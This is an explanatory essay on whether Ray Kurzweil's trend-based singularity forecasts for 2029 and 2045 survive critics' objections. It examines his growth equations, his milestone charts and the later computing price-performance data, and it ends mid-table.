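# Do singularity forecasts based on trend lines answer the practical objections to them?

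## What do singularity forecasters predict, and how do they get a date from a trend?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change faster than people can follow. Its best-known forecaster is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who works at Google. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045. He bases both dates largely on a historical trend in the price of computing power.

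The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that this usually happens because the function goes towards infinity. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) traces the technological sense to a 1950s remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design their successors without human help. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, used the word "singularity" in a 1986 novel and then in a 1993 paper, where he tied the event to the arrival of entities with greater than human intelligence. Kurzweil took up the term and added the idea that people merge with their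 machines, through brain-computer interfaces and nanotechnology, and so keep up with the change.

The difference between the two senses matters because several technology executives now claim that the singularity has already begun. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk said so in January 2026, that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund the same in October. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only "in the foothills". Clark was using Vinge's idea, which he described as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to match. That could be true in 2026 without settling whether Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is right, since his singularity also requires brains joined to computers.

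Good and Vinge also argue differently from Kurzweil. They reason that a machine able to design a better machine will start a runaway process of self-improvement, which gives a mechanism but no date. Kurzweil measures a quantity over many decades, extends the curve, and reads off the year it crosses a threshold. He believes in self-improvement too. In the 2001 essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and faster than today's, who spend their first year making themselves more intelligent still. But his dates don't depend on self-improvement. A reader who doubts every date can still expect a runaway process, and accepting the trend in computing doesn't commit anyone to expecting one. The practical objections concern the argument from trends.

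### Four shapes of growth

Much of the dispute depends on which curve the data follow. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles, or very nearly doubles, in its first ten years. Four common curves fit that early growth.

Under exponential growth, the quantity grows at a constant percentage rate and keeps doubling every ten years. It forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Under double exponential growth, the growth rate also grows exponentially, so the quantity doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second and four times in the third. Its line bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (ten years, then five, then two and a half), so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. An S-curve, whose standard form is the logistic curve,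 starts out like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling, which is 100 in this example.

| | Start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | infinite | – | – | – |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 91 |

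After thirty years the exponential has reached 8 and the S-curve 7.5. Few historical measurements are precise enough to distinguish the two, but by the end of the century the exponential is eleven times as high as the S-curve. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about any ceiling that growth has not yet come near.

An exponential curve also has no special point on it. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. An ordinary graph does appear to have such a part, but its position depends on the scale of the vertical axis. His claim is fair if it means that the quantity has become large compared with something people care about. His older illustration makes this clearer. An inventor asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on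 the second, four on the third, and so on. By the middle of the board, the emperor owes about four billion grains, a large field's worth. He notices only then, although the number has doubled on every square. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that computers had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which put them at the start of the second half of the board.

### The law of accelerating returns

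Kurzweil attributes the trend to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he says applies to every evolutionary process, including biological evolution and technology. Each stage produces more capable methods, which help produce the next stage. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use computers to design new ones. In a second feedback loop, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this raises the rate of growth itself.

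A single technique does not improve forever, and Kurzweil's law accounts for this. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, calls each technical way of doing a job a paradigm and describes its progress as an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. As a paradigm matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money moves to it. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and hold the vacuum. By then transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios. In his account, the overall exponential is a series of S-curves, and computing has gone through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years,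 describes only the fifth.

The law is hard to test in its general form because Kurzweil says that "order", meaning information that fits a purpose, grows in any evolutionary process, but gives no unit for it. He does claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and he supports this with charts of historical milestones. For computing, he tracks the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys, and he gets his dates from that number. Critics directly attack another premise of the 2004 statement, that the resources behind the growth are "relatively unbounded".

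### The derivation

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the law into equations. He uses V for the power of computation per unit cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t for time. He begins with two statements:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In words, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the proportions. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so that knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge already there. The solution is ordinary exponential growth:

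W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

He then brings in the second feedback loop. Let N stand for the resources that society puts into computing, and let N also grow exponentially, N = c₃ exp(c₄t). If knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power and resources together, dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution becomes

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

where W₀ is now simply a constant. An exponential sits inside another exponential, and this is double exponential growth.

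Only part of this rests on data. Both opening equations are assumptions. Kurzweil defends the first as conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, as when a better circuit design, a better chip layout and a faster algorithm each improve performance. He offers no measurement for the second, and could hardly do so, since W has no unit. The exponential growth of N is also an assumption, though some economic history supports it. The measurements are of V. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This shrinking doubling time is consistent with double exponential growth.

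So the equations show only that two particular feedback loops, of exactly the right strength, would produce the pattern in the data, not that computing must grow this way. If the second equation is written as dW/dt = Wᵃ, Kurzweil's result requires a to be 1. If knowledge becomes harder to find as it accumulates, a is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. With a equal to one half, for example, W grows only with the square of time. Exponentially growing resources would make growth exponential again, but no faster than that, and only for as long as spending kept growing.

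When a is greater than 1, the equation is hyperbolic and W becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil works through several such equations. In one, he follows his own remark that innovations multiply and lets the growth of knowledge depend exponentially on knowledge, dW/dt = Cᵂ with C greater than 1. W climbs slowly at first, then becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. Even dW/dt = W², which he calls modest, reaches infinity. He rejects all of these equations, arguing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and that the trends so far match a double exponential.

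He proposes dW/dt = W + W ln W in their place, by analogy with networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users. Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to each user, and he prefers n log n. He gives the solution as W = exp(eᵗ), again a double exponential. (Strictly, the equation gives exp(eᵗ − 1), which has the same shape.) A square law in the same place would have produced an infinity at a finite time. Whether growth in the appendix stays finite therefore depends on his estimate of the value of networks and his judgement about what is physically plausible.

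Kurzweil has kept to the position that growth will not become infinite. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and in 2024 he called the word singularity a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend so large a change. Critics who object that nothing grows to infinity are therefore attacking a claim he does not make. But his position makes it harder to get a date from the trend. A hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a specific date, whereas a double exponential stays finite in every year, so anyone who wants a date from it has to choose a threshold on other grounds.

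### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

The first threshold is the capacity of the human brain. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil puts it at about 10¹⁶ cps, his estimate of what it would take to reproduce the function of every brain region. He estimates that simulating each neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹ cps, which he gets by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² transactions per second and 10³ calculations per transaction. The 2024 book uses a lower figure, 10¹⁴ cps, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of it.

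These estimates span a factor of 100,000. At the sixteen-month doubling time Kurzweil gives in 2024, growth by that factor takes about 22 years, and tenfold growth takes between four and five. The great strength of arguing from an exponential is that even large errors in the target move the date by a tolerable amount, but this is true only as long as the trend holds. If the doubling time stretches to five years, growth by a factor of 100,000 takes more than eighty years.

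Kurzweil fits a curve to the twentieth-century data and, in the appendix, reads off three dates, none of which is 2029 or 2045. A thousand dollars would buy one human brain's worth of computing around 2023, one cent would buy the same amount around 2037, and a thousand dollars would buy the capacity of the whole human race around 2049. He takes that last capacity to be ten billion brains, or 10²⁶ cps.

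*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how the book's main text gets to 2045. Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps) in the early 2030s. By then the world will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computation, a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ cps, as much as all living human brains together. He does not call this the singularity because he does not think the expansion of intelligence will be profound enough yet. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, so the same trillion dollars will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year, which he considers a profound and disruptive transformation.

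The date depends on the choice of a billion, and nothing in the trend favors that figure over another. AI Impacts asks why the events of the mid-2040s would transform society when those of the early 2030s would not, and suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. Had Kurzweil chosen a million, with price-performance doubling every year, the date would have been ten years earlier. A smaller problem is that the calculation compares the computing power that factories produce in a year with the standing stock of human brains, though AI Impacts thinks this makes little difference if machines last only a few years. Another is that the book's two methods give slightly different dates, with the fitted curve in the appendix reaching 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 about four years after 2045.

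Kurzweil accepts that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence, which also needs software. According to AI Impacts, he expects the software on time because brain science is also growing exponentially. The resolution of brain scanning doubles every year, databases of brain data double about as fast, and working models follow soon after the data. If so, engineers could copy the brain's methods into machines by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts notes that he never converts this progress into an estimate in years or compares it with the pace of hardware. The argument shows that understanding of the brain is improving fast, but not how much of that understanding a machine would need.

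The forecast for 2029, which Kurzweil first published in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), comes from the hardware and software forecasts together. AI Impacts finds no separate calculation behind it. Kurzweil originally predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with a machine and with people could not tell which was which. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he describes as much more difficult than other versions of the test. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said that his 2029 prediction covered both passing this test and human-level AI (AGI), by which he means a machine able to do whatever a person can. These are different claims, because a machine could be convincing in conversation and still fail at much human work. Kurzweil brings the two claims closer by arguing that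 a machine would have to hide its superiority in most fields to pass a proper test, for instance by not solving every mathematics problem instantly.

He has not moved either date. The 2024 book repeats both, and ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news item of September 2026, reports that he still stands by them. But the size of the event he predicts has changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold". The 2024 book puts the expansion at "many millions-fold", and the Romanian agency Mediafax quotes a *Guardian* interview in which he says a million times. The figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, the threshold has fallen by a factor of up to a thousand, equivalent to ten to thirteen years of doublings, without any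 change in the date.

### The objections Kurzweil set out to answer

In Chapter 9 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil lists fourteen criticisms and replies to them. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, by a website author named Alan, reproduces the list and much of the chapter. Eight of the criticisms are practical, meaning they concern whether, when, and for whom the predicted changes will arrive. The replies below are summaries of Kurzweil's own.

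| Criticism | What the critics object | Kurzweil's reply in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Incredulity | The changes are unbelievable, and past futurists have predicted badly | Nobody can predict single products, but overall price-performance follows a smooth trend |
| Malthus | Exponential growth exhausts its resources | Limits exist, but computing will not reach them until long after the singularity |
| Software | Hardware races ahead while software stands still | Software improves too, if more slowly, and the brain supplies a design to copy |
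| Complexity of neural processing | The brain is too intricate to model | Researchers have already modelled several dozen regions, and the genome holds a manageable amount of design information |
| Failure rates | Complex systems fail more and more often | Critical systems fail very rarely, and human intelligence is imperfect too |
| Lock-in | Huge investments in old energy and transport systems block new ones | The exponential trends are in information technology, which lock-in has not slowed |
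| Government regulation | Regulation will slow or stop progress | It has had little measurable effect so far |
| Rich-poor divide | Only the rich will benefit | Falling prices soon make these technologies almost free |

Kurzweil's discussion of incredulity is mostly about plain disbelief, but it also covers the more serious objection that the future is difficult to predict. The objection about the rich and the poor is a different kind, because a critic could accept every predicted date and still raise it.

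The remaining six are largely philosophical. Some critics say that digital machines are too rigid to match the analog brain, that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the microtubules of neurons, or that the Church-Turing thesis, a principle about what any computer can compute, rules out machine minds. Others say that a program which manipulates symbols understands nothing (John Searle's Chinese Room argument), that matter alone cannot account for mind, or that machines lack the wholeness of living organisms. We can judge a forecast from trends without settling these objections. Any one of them, if right, would mean that no amount of computing power could produce a mind like a human one, but refuting them all would add no support for the 2045 date.

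None of the fourteen headings covers the objection that a forecaster selected the data points to suit the curve, or the objection that the choice of a billion is arbitrary.

### What would count as an answer

Kurzweil has a reply to every objection on his list, so the existence of a reply settles little. To count as an answer, a reply should first address the objection as the critic put it. Critics who raise lock-in are thinking of power stations and transport networks, so pointing out that the internet grew quickly doesn't address their objection. Kurzweil's further claim that nanotechnology will transform energy and transport does address it, and that is the claim that needs evidence.

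The reply to an objection should also rest on something other than the trend in dispute. Kurzweil answers the objection that the future is hard to predict by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas. Physicists have tested those laws independently of any particular gas. The corresponding law for technology is the law of accelerating returns, but the critic doubts that law, and the main evidence for it is the curve Kurzweil wants to extend. His reply to the criticism from Malthus is better in this respect because it relies on how little matter and energy a computation physically requires, which a critic can check without believing in any trend.

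Finally, the reply should imply something that could turn out false. "Regulation has had little measurable effect" meets this test, because observers can measure the effect of later regulation. The cascade of S-curves is harder to test. If a new paradigm always takes over when an old one fades, the forecaster can explain any slowdown as the gap between two paradigms. The claim becomes testable only when the forecaster says in advance how long a gap would count against it.

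## Do the charts of historical milestones show real acceleration?

Kurzweil's best-known milestone chart, "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near*, runs from the origin of life to the computer. Each point is a milestone. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic.

Another list in the same book dates agriculture to 11,000 years ago and the next milestone, the wheel and writing, to about 4,900 years ago. Agriculture therefore goes at 11,000 years on the horizontal axis and at 6,100, the gap between the two milestones, on the vertical axis. The industrial revolution, 225 years ago on this list, came 125 years before a milestone that groups radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, so it goes at 225 and 125. Plotted this way, milestones from the whole history of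 life fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present. Kurzweil takes the line as evidence that change has accelerated continually and that technology carries on smoothly from biological evolution.

The dates on the chart have respectable sources. *Countdown to Singularity*, a note on the book's website, cites more than twenty works, including papers on early fossils, the first mammals and a Stone Age hut in Israel. These works help to establish when each event happened, but they can't establish whether it belongs on the chart or whether other events should be there too.

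### Lanier's charge and the fifteen lists

Five years before the book came out, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist, he wrote, could plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration would wind down. In another example, from his own childhood, someone in the 1960s could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights at shrinking intervals, and concluded that moral progress would reach a singularity in about 1969. Lanier thought the trends were real, but that they ran into obstacles or were absorbed by other processes.

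Lanier objected to both the computing graphs and the milestone charts, but Kurzweil's reply, published by Edge, covers only the computing graphs. Kurzweil says that adding more points makes his exponential graphs clearer, and he asks whether Lanier really imagines that some calculating device from 1901 offers better price-performance than the devices of 2001. This is a good defence of the computing graphs because calculations per second per dollar can be measured, so a doubter can look for a machine that Kurzweil left out and see where it falls. The milestones have no unit of importance for comparing the wheel with the first flowering plants, so a doubter who adds an event to the chart has no way to show that it belongs there.

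In his 2005 book, Kurzweil argues that the straight line does not depend on his own selection of events. He plots fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which fits the history of the universe into a single year. The compilers disagree about which events matter and when they happened, so the points form a band, but the band is still straight. Another chart combines related events from the different lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which removes most of the scatter.

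The physicist Theodore Modis assembled these data. His *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) used thirteen sets of milestones to study how quickly the world becomes more complex. When a journal asked him to review Kurzweil's book, he objected to how it used his work. Modis (2006) says in *The Singularity Myth* that one set consisted of his own guesses. Another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, and Modis added them. In each case, the other twelve sets heavily influenced his choices. Some of the material had other weaknesses. For example, one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

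Kurzweil reached fifteen lists by adding one that was the average of thirteen others. Excluding that average, the guesses and the list that Modis dated leaves twelve. Of these, only Sagan's covers the whole span from the big bang to the internet. The others come from specialists who each covered part of it, and an event that a student of early humans considers decisive may not be as important as one chosen by a geologist. Modis also complains that Kurzweil neither checked the dates nor estimated their uncertainty.

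Twelve lists would still be a fair number if their errors were independent. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from list to list, such as a doubtful date for the first mammals, but not a bias that every compiler shares. All of the compilers were looking back from the late twentieth century.

### Why remembered events fall on a straight line

Suppose a compiler knows less about events the older they are, and ends up with one milestone for each factor of ten in age. The resulting list looks like this:

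| Age of milestone (years) | Age of next milestone (years) | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 900,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 90,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Every gap is nine-tenths of the milestone's age. On Kurzweil's axes the points make a perfectly straight line, whatever the events are.

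The true pace could even have been constant. If one important event had happened every thousand years since life began, there would be about 9 between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and about 900,000 between 100 million and a billion years ago. A compiler might still pick three evenly spaced events from each period, because old evidence is scarce and people care more about recent things. The chart would again be straight, and progress would appear to be a hundred thousand times faster in the more recent period.

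The axes help produce the line. Every milestone on a list happened before the present, so the gap between one milestone and the next can't exceed the earlier one's age, and no point can lie above the diagonal. A point can fall far below the diagonal only if the list contains two ancient events close together, such as two that happened a thousand years apart a billion years ago. Geologists can rarely date events that old so precisely, and an encyclopedia would be unlikely to list both.

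The real data follow much the same pattern as the invented list. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints the canonical milestones with their dates, leaving out the big bang. In 25 of the 26 steps, the earlier milestone is 1.5 to 4 times as old as the next, and the typical ratio is almost exactly 2.

The human viewpoint is easiest to see in the biological entries. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), a blog post, quotes the biologist PZ Myers, who objected to Kurzweil's use of mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations. Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so that cows were "tracking along with us primates" for the first few billion years of the chart, and asked whether they had been on course for the singularity too. On Modis's list, all eight milestones between the first primates and rock art concern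 apes or humans. Kurzweil can reply that he follows the human line because it led to the species that makes technology. That is reasonable to study, but it means choosing events with the outcome in mind, and the divisions we find familiar will always be concentrated near our own species.

The acceleration is still real. Stone Age people made hand axes to much the same pattern for more than a million years, and a compiler's poor memory of the distant past doesn't explain that. But the chart would look almost the same if the acceleration had been far weaker, so we can't use it to measure how strong the acceleration was.

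### The same chart from an earlier date

Other critics accepted the milestones and extended the line. In *The Singularity*, a 2005 post for Washington Monthly, the blogger Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil that machines will become intelligent, but objected that the last point on the chart lay about thirty years in the past. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

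Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, drew a more general conclusion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity in 1800. The time axis counts backwards from whatever year the author calls the present, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards zero as the line approaches that year. Changing to an ordinary scale doesn't fix this, because the steep part of the curve then moves with the end of the chart.

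A rough check using Modis's dates suggests that Franklin's chart would have looked very like Kurzweil's. Measured from 1800 instead of 2000, the wheel and writing are about 4,700 years old, Greek democracy 2,240, the fall of Rome 1,240, the Renaissance 340 and the industrial revolution 25. From the wheel to the Renaissance, each milestone is still roughly two to four times as old as the next. The industrial revolution is too recent to fit the pattern, but so is the internet when the list is measured from 2000.

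In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He says a straight line can be extended into the future only when time is on a linear axis and the measured quantity is on a logarithmic one, and that even then the forecaster must check that the growth will not reach a limit. He is right about the axes, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present goes from ten years to one year to a tenth of a year and never reaches the present, so it cannot show the future. He writes that the milestone charts are meant only to show that acceleration has taken place.

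That reply answers Drum's point about weekly inventions, but if the chart cannot be extended, it cannot support a date for the singularity, despite its title, "Countdown to Singularity". The past acceleration it is supposed to show would also appear if the record of events faded with age. For forecasting, Kurzweil points to a different chart, with an ordinary time axis, which shows how quickly people adopted communication technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone. That chart covers little more than a century and only a handful of inventions.

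He has a better answer to Kelly's claim that no moment on the curve is special. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looks the same on a logarithmic chart, but it changed ordinary life. Again, though, his example is something people can count.

Kelly explains in a new introduction that he reposted the essay in 2026 because people still believe they are living through a technological singularity. He considers this a permanent illusion, in which the event always seems about to happen. A reader commented that a sudden change in how society works need not show up as a special point on a growth curve. Kelly agreed wholeheartedly, admitted that he had confused the two ideas, and wrote that such a change could come "any day now". His argument therefore counts against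 reading a date off the chart, but not against the runaway process that Good and Vinge described.

### What has happened since the lists ended

The last canonical milestone is the internet, which Modis dates to 1995 for his forecasts. He fitted two curves to the series. The exponential put the next milestone 13.4 years later, in 2008. The S-curve, on which the pace of change was already near its maximum, put it 38 years later, in 2033. The exponential soon gives absurd results. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that it required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which has three on his list.

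Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, written twenty years after the original paper, compared the two forecasts with events. The exponential forecast had placed milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis found none. He kept 2033 as the date of the next milestone, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and took the result to confirm that there is no need for a singularity.

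This test did use dates fixed in advance, from a fit to the same data Kurzweil used, but Modis decides what counts as a milestone. A supporter of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models, and claim three milestones roughly on schedule. Modis would presumably answer that none of them compares with the internet. Neither side has a rule for deciding which events qualify, and the existing list is no guide, since it counts the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik as one milestone.

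Modis has since changed his count. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) treats AI as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the internet, and expects the next in about 2050 to 2052. If AI became a milestone in the early 2020s, it came more than a decade after the first date on the exponential fit and about a decade before the date on the S-curve. The exponential still does worse, because it predicted a steady stream of milestones by then. But the S-curve also missed its date, and the slowdown it placed around 2000 was still to come in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026), which concludes that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing". Modis had written in 2006 that the data were too uncertain for anyone to take either fit seriously.

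### Korotayev's equation

The best case for the milestones comes from Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. He began as a sceptic, with what he calls "lots of complaints" about how Modis and others had described, selected and dated their events. He then turned the chart around. Instead of the years from one milestone to the next, he plotted the rate, which is one divided by that number of years, and found that a single equation fits the whole series:

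y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. The equation gives about one milestone a century around 1829, about one every thousand years around the year 29, and about one every billion years two billion years ago. The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean that the curve accounts for all the variation.

This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity in 2029. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in the same year, but he gets the date in another way. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential when Kurzweil's own data are not. The difference matters because Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic equations for the growth of knowledge. The curve also doesn't match his claim that the pace of progress doubles every decade. In Korotayev's equation, the rate takes a thousand years to double from the year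 29, a hundred years from 1829, and ten years only from about 2009.

A second list of turning points persuaded Korotayev. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled it without knowing of Modis's work, and it runs from the origin of life to the information revolution. Panov used entirely different sources, mostly Russian, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Yet the equation that best fits Panov's series has nearly the same form as the one for Modis's, with a constant of 1.886, an R² of 0.999 and a singularity in 2027. Korotayev concludes that evolution on Earth has followed a simple law for four billion years, although he thinks the two singularity dates are so close largely by coincidence.

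The agreement is striking, and it answers the crudest version of Lanier's charge. Neither Modis nor Panov had tried to fit this equation, so they didn't pick events to suit it. But we would also expect two lists with hardly any events in common to give the same curve if the curve came from how people space events when they look back. If each milestone is half as old as the one before it, the gap between them is half the older one's age, and the rate is 2 divided by that age. This is Korotayev's equation, except for the exact date from which he measures. His constant of 2.054 means that each milestone on the list is roughly half as old as the one before it.

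The high R² adds little evidence that the acceleration is real. The milestones' ages range from billions of years to decades, and almost any list spanning that range will have a high R² if its milestones become steadily sparser further back in time. A made-up list in which each milestone is a random 1.5 to 4 times as old as the next has an R² of about 0.998.

The date of 2029 depends on a few recent entries. For a milestone a billion years old, it makes no difference whether the curve ends in 2029 or in 2500. Only the last few gaps can fix the year, and the equation allows a calculation of the date that each of them implies on its own:

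| Gap between milestones | Length (years) | Date implied for the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy to the fall of Rome | 997 | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome to the Renaissance | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance to the industrial revolution | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution to radio, cars and aeroplanes | 125 | 2032 |
| Radio, cars and aeroplanes to DNA and the transistor | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the internet | 45 | 2042 |

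Someone fitting the curve in 1800 would have had only the first three of these gaps and older ones, which imply singularity dates centuries apart. The dates from the last three agree much better, but they depend on how Modis grouped twentieth-century events. If Sputnik were a separate milestone in 1957, seven years after the milestone that now includes it, that gap would imply a singularity in 1964. The date also depends on the method, since Panov got 2004 from his own series and Korotayev gets 2027 from it with a different technique.

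Korotayev does not expect an explosion. World population followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s and then began to level off, and he thinks the pace of evolution on Earth has already started to slow in the same way. Accepting his equation and its date does not settle whether an explosion or a slowdown follows, because the milestones end in 1995 and are compatible with both.

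## Has computing kept to the curve Kurzweil drew?

Kurzweil's computing data allow a stricter test than his milestones, because in 2005 he published the curve he expected them to follow. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, S stands for the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^E, where E = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

In 1900 the power on the fraction is zero, so E is 6 − 11, or −5. On this curve, $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, a little more than a day. In 2000 the power is 1, so E is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, and $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The first term of E grows 3.4-fold each century, and the growth rate of S rises with it, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

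| Year | cps for $1,000 on the 2005 curve | Doubling time in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 years |
| 2005 | 10^10.7 | 1.1 years |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 0.7 years |

In 2023, the curve reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for one human brain. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps by 2019, but his formula gives about one-eighteenth of that for that year.

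### Real machines since 2023

Kurzweil's own later figures show that computing has fallen behind his 2005 curve. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he says the latest machine on his chart delivers 135 billion cps per constant dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The 2005 curve is about 80 times higher. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of the 2005 book, makes the same comparison and puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. Inflation explains a little of the gap. US consumer prices rose by roughly 55% between 2005 and 2023, so $1,000 in 2005 money would have bought more computing, which shrinks the gap to a factor of about 50.

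The exact factor depends on what counts as a calculation. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits (binary digits), and a chip can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. Scientific work often needs 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks run well with 16, 8 or even 4. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit speed. According to its notes, AI training usually runs faster than the chart suggests because it uses fewer bits per number.

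*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists prices and speeds for several chips of that year. It understates the low-precision speed of the Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, but a commenter supplied the missing figures. *Chip performance per dollar*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives comparable data for 2025. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by their width in bits, so dividing by 8 gives the highest possible number of 8-bit operations per second. The table combines the two sources.

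| Year | Chip | Type of operation | Operations per second for $1,000 | How many times higher the 2005 curve is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 ($1,600) | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210 |
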